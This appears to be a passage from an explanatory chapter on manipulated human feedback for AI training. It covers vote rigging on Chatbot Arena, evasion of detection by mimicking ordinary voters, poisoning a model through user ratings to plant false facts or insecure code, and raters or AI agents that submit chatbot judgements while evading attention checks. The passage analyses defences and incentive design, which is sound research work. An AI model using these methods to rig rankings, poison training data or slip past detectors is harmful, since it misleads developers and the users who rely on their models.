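| 4th to 5th | 163 | 10,000 |
| 5th to 4th | 322 | 18,000 |
| 5th to 1st | 3,127 | 206,000 |
| 129th to 125th | 381 | 24,000 |

The attacker needs about sixty interactions for each vote on the target model, because the site picks models more or less at random and the target seldom appears. The extra interactions make the attack more conspicuous than the votes alone would.

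*Improving Your Model Ranking on Chatbot Arena by Vote Rigging* (Min, Pang and colleagues, 2025) found that an attacker can also raise a target model's rank by voting in contests where it doesn't appear, because Bradley-Terry scores all depend on one another. If the model just above the target loses to a third model, its score falls and the target may overtake it. In the paper's simulation, 20,000 votes of this kind raised a model by about ten places on average, compared with four for an attacker who voted only when the target appeared. Adding 100,000 honest votes at the same time reduced the gain by only about one place.

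Min and colleagues count every interaction as a vote, so their figure of 20,000 should be compared with the right-hand column of the table. They write that "hundreds" of votes are enough to improve a model's rank, though their main experiments use 20,000. In a more realistic version of the experiment, with 25 models and software that sometimes misidentified them, models rose three to five places on average.

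#### Defences against rigging

Both teams tested defences, but an attacker who knew about them could get around most. Suspending an account after 100 identical votes in a row removed 80% of the gain for an attacker who always abstained when the favourite was absent, but an attacker can avoid this check by varying those votes.

A more general test compares each account's votes with the usual pattern. It caught attackers who voted at random or voted for their favourite too consistently. But when Min and colleagues' attacker cast about a fifth of its votes as an ordinary visitor would, the detection rate fell to 20% and the attack lost less than 15% of its effect. This imitation is easy because the public leaderboard shows how ordinary visitors tend to vote. Huang and colleagues therefore tried adding a little noise to the published scores, so that anybody who copied them would stand out. More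 noise caught more attackers, but it also put the published ranking in the wrong order.

Min and colleagues also tried a filter that ignored a vote if the losing model had more than a 70% chance of winning, based on past results. The attack still raised its target model six places. Even if nobody cheated, a model with a 75% chance of beating another should lose a quarter of the votes between them, and the filter would delete all of those losses. It would therefore be hard for a model that visitors had underrated early on to recover.

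Huang and colleagues told Chatbot Arena's developers about the weakness in August 2024 and worked with them on a response. The site already had bot protection, limits on activity and checks for malicious users. By January 2025 the developers were adding logins and another test to tell people from bots. They also said they knew of no attempt to manipulate the ranking.

That is only weak reassurance, because an attempt might have gone unnoticed. On 13 October 2024, Zhao and colleagues used a program to send 100 prompts to the live site and got past its bot checks. They voted only for ties, to avoid affecting the results. A fifth of the answers came from a family of models released two days later, presumably because the site shows new models more often to collect votes quickly. A developer who knows when this will happen needs far fewer interactions to manipulate the ranking. *The Leaderboard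 Illusion* (2025), a paper on other problems with the ranking, points out that the site told developers when testing of their models would begin and under what alias, which may make manipulation easier.

### Planting false content through feedback

Rigged votes on a leaderboard distort the ranking without changing the models, but when a developer trains on users' ratings, hostile users may be able to change what the model says to everyone. In *LLM Hypnosis*, Hillel, Bhagwat and colleagues (2025) studied an attacker who, like any other user, can only write prompts and rate the replies.

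Researchers trained a small open model on 2,000 rated replies, 200 of which came from a simulated attacker who wanted the model to treat an imaginary animal as real. Given a choice between a true and a false statement about the animal, the model chose the false one between 51% and 65% of the time, up from 5%. Its score on a test of general knowledge hardly changed, so a developer who checked only that score would have missed the attack.

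Diluting hostile ratings with ordinary ones gave little protection. In an experiment with false financial news, 100 hostile ratings mixed with 10,000 ordinary ones led the model to choose the false statement 73% of the time, up from 34% with no hostile ratings. Hillel and colleagues suggest that the number of hostile ratings matters more than their share, because ordinary ratings concern other subjects and don't counteract them. Someone who rates replies about an obscure subject may have no competition, unlike the bots in the two-way vote, which had to compete with 999,000 people judging the same question.

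The effect was much weaker when the model wrote its own answers, as it does in normal use. In most of these tests it reverted to what it had learned before the training. Even when half of 10,000 ratings were hostile, only 16% of its answers contained the false content. Code was the exception. The model included an insecure setting that the attacker had promoted in 60% of its answers to coding requests. Hillel and colleagues think it is easier to reinforce something a model already does sometimes than to teach it a new fact.

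They also write that a second training method produced comparable effects, but the figures they give for it are much lower, at 11% on the choice between statements and 5% in free answers. They tested models with about 7 billion parameters, without the filters that a large company might apply. The experiments show that ratings from a few hundred interactions can change more than a model's tone, but not that anybody has done this to a commercial chatbot.

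### Detecting false feedback

**Login and rate limits** make false feedback more expensive, whether or not they identify who is behind it. Huang and colleagues write the cost of an attack as

$$C = \lceil N/m \rceil \, c_{\text{account}} + N c_{\text{action}} + c_{\text{detector}}$$

where $N$ is the number of interactions, $m$ is the most that one account may make, and the three costs are those of an account, an interaction and the software that recognises the chosen model. Without any defences one account is enough, and the attack costs little more than the software, about $440. With a limit of 100 interactions per account, the 206,000 interactions that take a model from fifth place to first would require 2,060 accounts.

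Refusing repeated prompts could raise the attacker's costs further. Huang and colleagues estimate that preparing the software for each new prompt costs about $2.20, which would bring the same attack to roughly $450,000. That estimate may be too high, since Min and colleagues' software picked the right model out of 25 about 79% of the time on prompts it had not seen in training.

Limits also affect honest users. Huang and colleagues mention the median user's activity as a possible limit, which would restrict nearly half of all users. Logins reduce people's privacy, because the site learns an email address, a phone number or a social media profile. Huang and colleagues warn that visitors may then use the site differently. If they stop asking about their debts or their health, the feedback will represent those subjects less well.

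A developer who only wants clean training data can cap the number of ratings it uses from each account without limiting how many messages people send. If ten accounts had sent the 1,000 false hearts in the earlier example, counting at most one heart per account would leave ten false hearts. The cap would also discard some hearts from real enthusiasts, who are probably over-represented anyway.

**Device and network traces** can link accounts that one operator runs, since the accounts may share an internet address or an unusual combination of browser version, screen size and installed fonts. These checks catch somebody who opens a thousand accounts on one machine, but also students in one hall of residence, or customers of a mobile network that gives many phones the same address. People who use a VPN, which hides their own internet address, to escape censorship look much like people who use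 one for fraud. Smith allegedly used VPNs and dummy email addresses, according to Engadget's *Alleged fraudster got $10 million in royalties using robots*. Zhao and colleagues note that determined attackers can keep changing addresses. Device profiling also intrudes considerably on privacy, because a profile can be used to track somebody from site to site, and the user can't simply delete it as they could a cookie.

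**Timing** exposes crude programs, though a program can pass many timing tests just by waiting. A heart that arrives half a second after a 400-word reply is suspect, and an account that writes once a minute all night probably has no person behind it. But fast hearts also come from people who tap without reading, whose hearts are worth little, and from people who read the reply as it appears on the screen, whose hearts are valid. Software for disabled users can also produce odd patterns of clicks and keystrokes. Even a list of times shows roughly when somebody sleeps and works, and detailed records of typing and mouse movement may reveal a tremor.

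**Clusters of accounts that act alike** are harder to hide, because the operator wants all of them to do the same thing. Smith's scheme looked ordinary song by song, and counting plays per account would not have been conclusive either. If all of his bots, which numbered up to 10,000, had been on YouTube Music in April 2023, each would have played about 270 songs a day. That is more than most people could manage, but a café that plays music all day could reach it. A café would not, however, play almost nothing but one man's songs, as thousands of these accounts did.

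Real people also act alike. Fans may follow an appeal to vote for a model, and a class of students may send a chatbot the same homework question on the same evening. If the fans vote sincerely, each vote is a real judgement, but together the votes overstate how popular the model is. A developer could give such a group less weight without treating its members as frauds. Unusual output doesn't prove fraud either. Engadget describes a musician, Matt Farley, who has uploaded tens of thousands of songs, some only a few seconds long, in what seems to be a legitimate business. Finding groups of accounts that behave alike requires long records of what each account did and which others acted similarly, and those records could also identify the members of a union or a religious group.

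**Proof of personhood** asks each account holder to show that they are a real person, and ideally that they have only one account. The evidence might be a government document, a phone number or an iris scan. This addresses the main weakness of the other checks, that one operator can look like thousands of users. But it shuts out people who have no suitable document or don't want to provide one, and it harms privacy more than the other checks do if the site keeps the evidence. Cryptographic schemes can reduce that harm by letting an outside body confirm that someone is a unique person without telling the site who they are.

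Checking that a user is a real person also can't establish that this person does the judging. Smith enlisted people in the United States and abroad to register accounts under fake names, and a check at registration might have confirmed only that a real person was registering. Huang and colleagues concede that an attacker with enough money could hire many people to vote, and that no defence they considered would fully prevent this.

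All of these tests make mistakes, and when bots are rare, most of the accounts they flag belong to people. Huang and colleagues set their voting-pattern test to flag about 1% of honest users. Suppose a test with that error rate catches 90% of bots, and each of the million replies in the earlier example went to a different account. The test would flag 900 bots and 9,990 people, so suspending every flagged account would punish about eleven people for each bot. Leaving the flagged accounts' hearts out of the training data does much less harm, since 989 genuine hearts and 100 false ones remain, and the false share drops from 50% to about 9%. Lowering it to 1% would require catching about 99% of the bots. The developer should also check whose feedback the test removes, because if it mostly flags VPN users or disabled people, the reward model will learn less about what those people want.

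Capable AI agents make behavioural tests less reliable. An agent can work through an ordinary browser, pause as if reading, and write a different prompt each time. It can also judge most answers sensibly and vote dishonestly only in the few cases that matter, much as Min and colleagues' attacker escaped detection by mixing in normal votes. Ticong reports that automated traffic increasingly resembles normal browsing. Help Net Security's *Bad bots make up 40% of internet traffic* describes AI agents as a third category beside good and bad bots, and says legitimate and malicious automation are hard to tell apart because both use the same channels and infrastructure.

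Even a perfect test for automation would not show which signals are useful for training, because an agent may be acting for a real customer. When an agent copies code, runs it and finds that it works, the copy may be better evidence of quality than many people's likes. But a like that an agent gives because a page asked for one reflects no one's judgment. Developers could ask agents to identify themselves and then keep their signals separate, which would help with agents that identify themselves correctly. Paid raters who pass their work to an AI create a similar problem, since a real person has logged in but software has made the choice.

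## Inattentive raters and raters who hand the work to AI

An employer can train, test and dismiss its paid raters, so it has far more control over them than a developer has over users who tap a heart icon. Some paid raters still submit choices without judging the answers.

### Ways to rate without judging

Some inattentive raters click at random. Others follow a rule, such as always picking the left-hand answer or the longer one, and some read only the opening lines. Lambert warns that preference data tends to favour long answers and certain formatting, and that the beginning of an answer can influence the choice too much. Careful raters have these biases too, so a dataset that favours long answers doesn't prove that anyone was skimming.

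Good raters can also become careless. Someone who reads every word in the morning may be skimming by late afternoon, and time limits can also lead raters to skim. Bianet's *Humans in the machine* describes a communications expert who took contract work for a leading AI lab. Soon after she started, the client cut the time allowed for each task and withheld pay for tasks that ran over. At 240 words a minute, two 400-word answers take more than three minutes to read, so a rater with a two-minute limit would have to skim to be paid.

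Raters can also paste the task into a chatbot and submit whatever it picks. Asking raters for written explanations makes random clicking harder to hide, but it gives them another reason to use a chatbot, which will write the explanation too.

### How common these habits are

No published study appears to have measured how many raters of AI outputs click at random, follow a lazy rule or use a chatbot. Lambert calls the collection of preference data one of the most opaque parts of RLHF. He writes that, as of 2026, no developer of an open model has released all of its human preference data along with the methods used to collect it. The available evidence therefore comes from what raters have told journalists and from measurements of other kinds of online work.

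*People Training OpenAI's AI Fired for Using AI to Train the AI* (Cox, 2026) draws on internal documents and interviews with three contractors who work on OpenAI's models. Some of the projects involve more than ten thousand contractors. The rules forbid contractors to use AI, but one said that people lose their jobs for it "all the time". A fourth contractor, who had worked on models for several companies, admitted choosing answers at random or deliberately picking the worst one, but doubted that it made much difference because hundreds of other people were rating too.

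HuffPost Greece's *«Αιμομιξία» στην Τεχνητή Νοημοσύνη* relays similar interviews from New Scientist. One worker said only the most careless people get caught, because anyone who knows the signs of AI writing can tell the chatbot to avoid them. Another first used a chatbot to check her work against the guidelines, then found it easier to run everything through one. These accounts show that the practice exists, but people who agree to discuss it with journalists are not a random sample.

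*Artificial Artificial Artificial Intelligence* (Veselovsky, Horta Ribeiro and West, June 2023) was the first study to measure AI use in online piecework. The researchers paid 44 workers on Amazon Mechanical Turk, a marketplace for small online jobs, to summarise medical abstracts. They trained a classifier to recognise ChatGPT's summaries of the same abstracts, and estimated that workers had used AI for 33–46% of the 46 summaries, depending on how strict the classifier was.

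A month later, Veselovsky, Horta Ribeiro and colleagues repeated the task on Prolific, a platform for research participants, and estimated that about a third of workers used AI (*Prevalence and prevention of large language model use in crowd work*, 2023). Among another 720 people, directly asking workers not to use AI and showing the abstract as an image that could not be copied as text reduced the share from 27.6% to 15.9%. A vaguer request had little effect. Workers' own reports were unreliable, since only 11 of the 31 people whose AI use was nearly certain from other evidence admitted it.

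These figures are old, and people have more reason to use a chatbot for summarising than for choosing between two answers. Recent research focuses on AI agents that complete whole surveys. Westwood (2025), in *The Potential Existential Threat of Large Language Models to Online Survey Research*, reports that an AI respondent passed 99.8% of 6,000 attention checks, which are questions meant to expose people who aren't reading. This shows that AI can pass these checks, but not how often people use it to complete surveys. Rothschild, Barari and colleagues (2026), in *Reply to Westwood*, object that completing one survey is much easier than maintaining a believable account on a platform that tracks its members over time. One of these researchers works for Prolific, Rothschild used to advise it, and the journal that published Westwood's study rejected their reply.

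Surveys of the platforms give different estimates of AI use but find it worst on the same platforms. Retraction Watch's *Are AI chatbots infiltrating online survey data?* describes a Prolific-funded study that flagged AI use in fewer than 1% of about 4,800 responses from 12 companies, but in about 16% of 400 responses from Mechanical Turk. The study used only participants with high approval ratings, and outsiders can't check Prolific's detection tool.

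Zhang, Walatka and colleagues (2026), in *Estimating the threat of AI-agent responding across online survey platforms*, first tried their tests on 211 people who took the survey in person. Only 2.4% failed any of the five most effective tests, compared with 6% of respondents on Prolific and 41% on Mechanical Turk. Some who failed may have been people who looked up answers or pasted text, so the figures are not a count of AI agents.

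The tests may also miss a person who consults a chatbot and then types the answer, and this milder practice may be more common. *Recognising and mitigating LLM Pollution in online behavioural research* (Rilla, Werner and colleagues, 2026) reports a pilot study on Prolific in which 45% of participants copied or pasted text, or tried to, on a page with an open-ended question. Some may have had innocent reasons, such as translating the instructions.

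None of these people were judging AI outputs. Companies vet professional raters more closely than most survey platforms vet their members, but professional raters may do the same tedious task for weeks, so the rates among them could be lower or higher.

### What careless ratings do to a reward model

Suppose 80% of attentive raters prefer answer A to answer B, and 30% of all raters click at random. A's recorded share is then

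$$0.7 \times 0.8 + 0.3 \times 0.5 = 0.71$$

In the Bradley-Terry model, the gap between two scores is $\ln\frac{p}{1-p}$, where $p$ is the share that prefers A. The gap therefore shrinks from 1.39 to 0.90, and the developer needs about 2.6 times as many judgements to be equally sure that A is better. If the same 30% deliberately picked the worse answer, as Cox's fourth contractor sometimes did, A's share would fall to 62% and the gap to 0.49.

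Random clicking distorts the clearest verdicts most. If 99% of attentive raters reject a dangerous answer, the recorded share is 84%, and the gap falls from 4.60 to 1.68. The penalty for that answer should be more than three times the penalty for one that 80% of attentive raters reject, but in this data it is less than twice as large.

Raters who always choose the left-hand answer have the same effect as random clickers if the software shuffles the sides, because A appears on the left half the time. Without shuffling, A's share would be 86% if it always appeared on the left and 56% if it always appeared on the right. If a company always put its new model's answers on the left, the new model would win 65% of comparisons with an equally good old one. Nie and colleagues also shuffle the answers when they train a reward model that reads both at once, which keeps the model from learning to favor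 one position.

Shuffling does not help with raters who choose the longer answer, because switching an answer's side doesn't change its length. If 30% of raters do this, A's share is again 86% if A is longer and 56% if B is longer. Nie and colleagues remove pairs whose answers differ too much in length or in the number of emojis. This limits what the reward model can learn from length, but it also discards some pairs in which the longer answer was better because it was more thorough.

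#### Raters who share a chatbot

Now suppose that the 30% all submit the same chatbot's choice, and that it picks B. A's share falls to 56% and the gap to 0.24. This does much more damage than random clicking because these raters all make the same mistake. Having three people judge each pair helps less than one might expect, since about 22% of randomly chosen panels will contain at least two chatbot users.

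These raters can also rank above careful ones if an employer ranks raters by how often they agree with their colleagues. Suppose the chatbot picks the careful raters' favourite on only half of the pairs, but always gives the same answer to the same pair. Two careful raters agree with each other 68% of the time ($0.8^2 + 0.2^2$), a careful rater agrees with a chatbot user 50% of the time, and two chatbot users always agree. A careful rater therefore agrees with a randomly chosen colleague about 63% of the time, and a chatbot user does so 65% of the time.

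AI makes people's work more alike, although chatbot users don't agree perfectly because they use different models and instructions. The summaries that Veselovsky and colleagues classified as AI-written scored 45.6% on a measure of similarity, compared with 27.1% for the others.

People who only review an AI's suggestions also move towards its choices. In an experiment with 410 annotators, *Just Put a Human in the Loop?* (2025) found that AI suggestions did not make people faster, but made them more confident and shifted their labels towards the AI's. When the researchers used these labels to evaluate the AI, its score on some categories rose by as much as 0.56 on a scale from 0 to 1. Similarly, if raters consult a developer's chatbot while judging its answers, the developer will be grading the chatbot partly by the chatbot's own choices.

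Using AI doesn't always make the work worse. In Veselovsky and colleagues' study, the AI-written summaries kept 40% of the essential keywords, compared with 31% for the others. A rater might also sensibly use a chatbot to check a fact before choosing, and developers deliberately train on AI-generated preferences. But a developer who wants an AI's judgements can get them directly, probably for less money, and will know which model produced them.

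### Detecting inattention

#### Gold questions

A gold question is a rating task whose right answer the employer already knows, mixed in with the ordinary ones. One answer might give the wrong year for a famous event. A random clicker has a 50% chance of getting each question right. Suppose careful raters get 95% right. With ten gold questions and a pass mark of eight, 99% of careful raters would pass, but so would about 5% of random clickers. With twenty questions and a pass mark of sixteen, almost all careful raters would pass, along with 0.6% of random clickers.

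In test questions, the right answer should appear on the left and right equally often, and be the shorter one as often as the longer one. Otherwise a rater might pass by following a lazy rule, such as always picking the longer answer. Spreading the test questions over a shift lets the employer see whether accuracy drops as raters tire.

Gold questions need clear right answers, so they test whether a rater is reading, but not whether the rater has good judgement. They also offer little protection against AI. *How online studies must increase their defences against AI* notes that such checks were adequate when the main concern was human error, but language models can follow complex instructions. An employer could write questions that current chatbots get wrong, but would have to replace them as chatbots improved.

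#### Repeated items

Employers can also show a rater the same pair twice, some time apart and with the sides swapped. A careful rater will usually choose the same answer both times, and a random clicker will do so half the time. Someone who always clicks on the left will switch answers. Someone who always picks the longer answer will also choose the same answer both times, so the employer needs gold questions to catch that habit.

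#### Signs of AI use

The documents that Cox obtained tell reviewers to judge the overall pattern of a contractor's work rather than rely on a single clue, such as repetitive words, punctuation typical of AI, or very fast work. They forbid automated AI detectors as unreliable. They also tell reviewers not to explain their suspicions, because contractors who know the signs can hide them more easily.

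Zhang and colleagues found that the best single test was to check typing patterns, such as text that appears with too few keystrokes. A rater who only clicks on one of two answers types nothing, so this test works only when the task includes some writing. But one expert who knew all the tests built an agent that always escaped detection. The agent took 22.5 minutes per survey, compared with 8.2 for a person, and cost $6.23 for every $1 it earned. Professional rating may pay enough to make such an agent profitable.

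#### Agreement and the Dawid-Skene method

When nobody knows the right answer, employers can compare raters with one another. The statisticians A. P. Dawid and A. M. Skene published a method for this in 1979. It estimates the right answers and each rater's accuracy together, in a repeated cycle:

1. Treat the majority's choice on each pair as correct.
2. Calculate how often each rater made the correct choice.
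3. Recalculate the probability that each answer is correct, giving more weight to accurate raters.
4. Repeat steps 2 and 3 with the new probabilities until the estimates stop changing.

For example, suppose Ana, Ben and Cho judge the same 100 pairs. They all agree on 45, Ana is the odd one out on 13, and Ben and Cho are each the odd one out on 21. Ana therefore matches the majority on 87 pairs, and Ben and Cho on 79 each. But Ben and Cho agree on only 58 pairs, while each agrees with Ana on 66. This suggests that Ana is right more often than the majority vote implies, and the estimates eventually settle at 90% accuracy for her and 70% for each of the others.

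If Ana chooses A and the others choose B, the odds in favour of A are then

$$\frac{0.9/0.1}{(0.7/0.3)\times(0.7/0.3)} \approx 1.65$$

assuming that A and B were equally likely to be right beforehand. The probability that A is right is 62%, even though two of the three raters chose B. The full method estimates separate error rates for different right answers, so it can also identify a rater who makes most of their mistakes when the right-hand answer is better.

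The calculation assumes that raters make mistakes independently. If Ben and Cho used the same chatbot, they might agree on all 100 pairs while each still agreed with Ana on 66. The method would then put Ben's and Cho's accuracy at 100% and Ana's at 66%.

### What response time can show

Rating software records how long each judgement takes, and some of those times are implausibly short. A rater who judges two 400-word answers in 20 seconds would have to read 2,400 words a minute to finish both. But such a fast judgement can still be sound if one answer begins by refusing a harmless request and the other plainly does what the user asked.

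The drift-diffusion model, which psychologists use to explain quick decisions, describes how speed depends on both the choice and the person. While someone compares two answers, evidence builds up in favour of one or the other, with random ups and downs along the way. The person decides when the balance reaches a threshold $b$ in favour of A or $-b$ in favour of B. The average speed at which evidence for A builds up is the drift, $v$, which is larger when A is clearly better. With the noise scaled to 1 and no initial leaning, the probability of choosing A and the average decision time are

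$$P(A) = \frac{1}{1+e^{-2bv}} \qquad\qquad E[T] = \frac{b}{v}\tanh(bv)$$

The first formula is the Bradley-Terry model with a score gap of $2bv$. The second adds information about how strong the preference is. With $b = 1$, a choice that splits people evenly takes 1 unit of time on average, an 80% choice takes 0.87, a 99% choice 0.43 and a 99.9% choice 0.29. Counting votes in a hundred judgements would probably not distinguish a 99% preference from a 99.9% one, since either would produce at most a few dissenters, but choices with the stronger preference take a third less time.

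Li, Zhang and colleagues applied this idea in *Enhancing Preference-based Linear Bandits via Human Response Time* (2024). They found that using response times along with choices improved estimates of people's preferences, especially strong ones. The gain is less certain for long chatbot answers, because reading time makes up most of the recorded time and varies from person to person.

Careless raters also decide faster, because they settle for less evidence. If a rater lowers the threshold from 1 to 0.3 on the 80% choice, the average decision time drops from 0.87 to 0.09, but the rater picks A only 60% of the time. A developer who took every fast answer as a sign of a strong preference would give this rater's choices extra weight.

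To tell attentive raters from random clickers, an employer can compare each rater's times across many pairs. Attentive raters should be faster on easy pairs than on hard ones of similar length, while random clickers should take about as long on both. On gold questions, which have known answers, fast correct answers suggest the questions were easy, and fast wrong ones suggest carelessness. A long time is weak evidence of attention because the rater may have left the desk. Any of these patterns may also change once raters know that their pay depends on time.

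### Carelessness and honest disagreement

The Dawid-Skene method assumes that every pair has one right answer, but people who read carefully can still disagree about which reply is better, as Zhao and colleagues' four students often did. Suppose a fifth of raters consistently prefer short replies and the rest prefer long ones. If the employer removes that fifth for disagreeing with the majority, the longer reply's share of the votes will rise from 80% to 100%.

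Keeping only the pairs on which all three raters agree distorts the result in the same direction, making people look more united than they are. Random clicking has the opposite effect. If each rater has an 80% chance of choosing A, all three choose A 51.2% of the time and B 0.8% of the time. A therefore wins 98.5% of unanimous verdicts, and the score gap triples from 1.39 to 4.16.

Keeping only unanimous labels may be unnecessary for training. Nie and colleagues trained a reward model about as well on single labels as on unanimous verdicts from three annotators, but they needed the unanimous verdicts to measure the improvement. They got a similar result with a reward model that reads both answers together. Its accuracy rose by 5.0 to 5.8 percentage points when tested on unanimous pairs, depending on the training data, and by 1.5 to 2.4 points when tested on single labels.

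Label noise matters more in a test than in training, where scattered errors partly cancel over many examples. In a test, each wrong label makes a correct prediction count as a mistake. If a model's accuracy rises from 70% to 75% but a fifth of the test labels are wrong, its measured accuracy rises only from 62% to 65%.

On a limited budget, a developer might therefore buy one judgement for each of many training pairs and have three raters review each pair in a smaller test set. But unanimous pairs are probably easier than average, since even the untrained model did better on them than on single labels. A test of only these pairs is a poor measure of performance on questions that divide people. Nie and colleagues also limit their conclusion to judgements of how engaging a reply is, and suggest that factual tasks may need stricter agreement. When annotators decided whether the chatbot should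 offer an image, the team kept only the examples on which several annotators agreed.

An employer can compare the results of several checks before removing a rater for disagreeing. The table shows what to expect if the software shuffles the sides and the gold questions are balanced for side and length.

| Type of rater | Gold questions | Repeated pair, sides swapped | Agreement with colleagues |
|---|---|---|---|
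| Careful, with common tastes | Mostly right | Usually the same answer | High |
| Careful, with unusual tastes | Mostly right | Usually the same answer | Low |
| Clicks at random | Half right | Same answer half the time | At chance |
| Always picks the left | Half right | Never the same answer | At chance |
| Always picks the longer answer | Half right | Always the same answer | Depends on how often others prefer length |
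| Uses a chatbot | Mostly right | Usually the same answer | Often high, especially with other chatbot users |

Low agreement alone can't distinguish a rater with unusual tastes from a random clicker, but the other two checks can. None of the three can reliably distinguish a chatbot user from a careful rater with common tastes. Rilla and colleagues consider live supervised sessions the most dependable safeguard in research studies, though they take a lot of staff time. An employer could hold these sessions with a sample of raters, have each rater judge some earlier pairs again without a chatbot, and compare the two sets of choices.

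## Paying raters for time, clicks or agreement

Supervised sessions and gold questions help an employer find careless raters, but how it pays them affects how many become careless. *How Humans Help LLMs* (2025) assumes that, without monitoring, human nature will lead raters to give random answers to save effort, even if they don't intend to do bad work. Economists call this problem moral hazard, and it arises when an employer can't observe the effort it pays for.

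A rater who dislikes effort will read both answers only if they expect enough extra pay to make up for the effort. Under several common pay schemes, careful reading raises expected pay very little or even lowers it.

### What each kind of pay encourages

Raters paid by the hour earn the same whether they read or daydream, so an employer may add software that records mouse movements and keystrokes. But reading involves little of either, so a rater who spends three minutes on two long answers may look idle, while one who scrolls and clicks at random looks busy. The easiest way to look busy is to keep the mouse moving, and careful readers may have to do this too.

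Pay per task encourages rushing. Suppose a comparison pays 50 cents and takes four minutes to do properly. A careful rater earns $7.50 an hour, while one who skims each pair in a minute earns $30. Even if the employer accepts all careful work, skimming earns less only if more than three quarters of the skimmed work goes unpaid. Raters also compete for tasks, so on a crowded project a slow rater loses work to faster colleagues. The communications expert in Bianet's report enjoyed watching her earnings rise on a live dashboard, but her client cut the time allowed per task and tripled the project's workforce at the same time.

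Paying people for signs of attention, such as open windows or scrolling, encourages them to fake those signs. The browser extension Chatwait shows a line of advertising while ChatGPT, Claude or Gemini prepares a reply, and gives the user half of the revenue. An advertisement counts once it has been visible for five seconds, whether or not anyone looks at it. Chatwait's makers say heavy users typically earn $3–8 a month. Users could earn more by sending prompts they don't need, and the chatbot's developer might then mistake those prompts for real interest.

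Paying raters for agreement encourages them to guess what their colleagues will say. Suppose a rater prefers the shorter of two answers but expects only a third of colleagues to agree. Voting for the longer answer instead would raise the rater's chance of being paid from one in three to two in three. If everyone reasons this way, the minority's opinion disappears from the data. Raters who know that their colleagues usually choose the longer answer can also get paid without reading either one.

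### A contract based on gold questions

A bonus for passing gold questions can make reading worthwhile, as long as raters can't tell which questions are gold. Suppose reading an item properly costs a rater effort worth 5 cents, and one item in ten is gold. Attentive raters pass 95% of the gold items, and careless ones, who click at random, pass 50%. If the bonus for each pass is $B$ dollars, attention pays when

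$$0.1 \times (0.95 - 0.50) \times B > 0.05$$

The bonus must therefore exceed $0.05/0.045$, or about $1.11. With a $1 bonus, reading would add only 4.5 cents per item to the rater's expected pay, less than the 5-cent cost of the effort.

The employer faces a trade-off in choosing the share of gold items. The last column of the table gives the standard deviation of an attentive rater's total bonus over 100 items, which measures how much the bonus varies by luck.

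| Share of gold items | Bonus per pass must exceed | Bonus cost per new judgement | Variation in bonus over 100 items |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2% | $5.56 | 10.8 cents | $1.71 |
| 5% | $2.22 | 11.1 cents | $1.08 |
| 10% | $1.11 | 11.7 cents | $0.77 |
| 20% | $0.56 | 13.2 cents | $0.54 |
| 50% | $0.22 | 21.1 cents | $0.34 |

At the minimum bonus, an attentive rater expects about 10.6 cents per item, regardless of the share of gold items. Five cents of this covers the rater's effort, and a careless rater would collect the other 5.6 cents by luck. Using fewer gold items makes pay riskier without raising the total bonus. With two gold items in a hundred, one mistake on a gold item costs the rater $5.56, more than half of the $10.56 an attentive rater expects to earn. Using more gold items makes pay steadier, but the employer spends more of its budget on questions it can already answer.

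The required bonus rises sharply if raters learn to recognise gold items. Suppose they can recognise four out of five, read only those, and click at random on everything else. Reading the rest would improve their results on only a fifth of the gold items, so the bonus would have to exceed $5.11 instead of $1.11. If they could recognise every gold item, no bonus would be large enough to make them read the other items.

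Liu, Cai and colleagues (2025), in *Incentivizing High-Quality Human Annotations with Golden Questions*, recommend gold questions that have clear answers and look like ordinary tasks. They advise using a few tens to a hundred, because raters can find ways around a small set. To choose the questions, they had a reward model score ordinary preference pairs and kept those it was most certain about. On most of the six datasets they tried, when they took the tenth of pairs with the highest certainty, the model matched the human verdict on more than 90% of them.

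In an experiment with 90 annotators on Prolific, Liu, Cai and colleagues compared disguised gold questions with openly marked ones, such as "Please select the first option". The disguised questions were better at separating accurate annotators from inaccurate ones. The experiment didn't vary pay, so it doesn't show how much a bonus would increase effort. A reward model used to choose gold questions may also be confident in a wrong answer, for example because it scores longer responses higher, and raters who noticed the mistake would then fail the question. Liu, Cai and colleagues suggest that human experts check the shortlist.

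One possible contract pays raters a base wage, plus a single bonus if their estimated effort exceeds a pass mark. If raters' effort were fixed, adding gold questions would quickly make the test reliable. If a test with 25 questions wrongly failed 5% of good raters, one with 100 might fail about one in 160,000. But as the test becomes more precise, raters can ease off and still expect to pass. Their effort settles close to the pass mark, where luck still decides some results. With $n$ gold questions, the variance in who gets the bonus then falls only in proportion to $1/\sqrt{n \log n}$, so going from 25 questions to 100 reduces it by a factor of about 2.4. An employer using this contract should therefore expect roughly the effort that the pass mark requires.

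### Scoring raters against one another

Gold questions are hard to write for matters of taste, where careful people disagree. In such cases an employer can use peer prediction, a family of payment rules based on scoring a rater's answers against other raters' answers without knowing which are right.

The simplest rule, output agreement, pays two raters when they give the same answer. *Informed Truthfulness in Multi-Task Peer Prediction* (Shnayder, Agarwal and colleagues, 2016) explains why this can fail. Suppose two raters must say whether replies are friendly. In numbers from one of the paper's examples, both privately think "yes" on 40% of items, both think "no" on 30%, and they differ on the other 30%. If each match pays $1, honest raters earn an average of 70 cents per item. If both always answer "yes" without reading, they earn $1 per item.

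#### The Bayesian truth serum

In 2004 the psychologist Drazen Prelec published the Bayesian truth serum, a scoring rule in which people give their own answer and predict how others will answer. An answer scores well if it is more common than people predicted. Suppose 30% of people say "no" when the average prediction was 20%. Each "no" scores $\ln(0.30/0.20)$, or about 0.41, and each "yes" scores $\ln(0.70/0.80)$, or about −0.13. People also earn points for accurate predictions.

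The rule relies on the idea that holding an opinion is evidence that others hold it. Someone who thinks a reply is unfriendly will usually expect "no" answers to be more common than people predict on average. According to *Learning and Strongly Truthful Multi-Task Peer Prediction* (2020), this was the first peer prediction rule for a single question that didn't require the designer to know in advance how people's opinions were related. But it assumes a large group whose members share the same background beliefs and update them consistently. Shnayder and colleagues doubt that rules of this kind will be widely adopted, because asking for predictions makes the task cumbersome and people are bad at reasoning about probabilities.

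#### Subtracting the agreement that habit would produce

Anirban Dasgupta and Arpita Ghosh proposed a scoring rule in 2013 that needs only the raters' answers, as long as each rater judges several items. A rater gains one point for agreeing with another rater on an item they both judged, and loses one point if their answer to a second item matches the other rater's answer to a third. Since the second and third items are unrelated, matches between those answers show only how often the two raters would agree by habit or chance.

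In the example, honest raters agree on 70% of shared items. Each says "yes" 55% of the time, so their answers to unrelated items match 50.5% of the time ($0.55^2 + 0.45^2$). Their average score is the difference, 0.195. Two raters who always say "yes" score zero, because they gain a point for matching on the shared item and lose one for matching on unrelated items. Random clickers also average zero. If reading an item costs a rater 5 cents and every item counts, reading is worthwhile only if a point is worth more than about 26 cents and colleagues also read.

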